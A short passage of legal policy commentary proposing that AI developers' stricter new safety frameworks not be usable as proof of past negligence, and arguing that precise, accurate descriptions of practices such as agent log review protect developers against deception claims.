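Legislators could reduce the incentive to hide problems by borrowing a rule from negligence law. If a shop repairs a broken step after someone falls, the injured person generally can't use the repair to prove that the shop was negligent, because allowing this would discourage repairs. A similar rule could stop claimants from using a stricter new framework as proof that the old one was careless. The rule should not cover facts about what happened, or developers could keep an incident out of evidence by describing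 it in a safety report.

Under deception law, developers can also be specific safely by describing accurately what they do. If Larkfield replaces "we monitor our agents robustly" with "we review our agents' logs within 24 hours, but not at weekends", customers will find the new sentence less reassuring, but it would be hard to call misleading, and a reviewer could check it against the logs.
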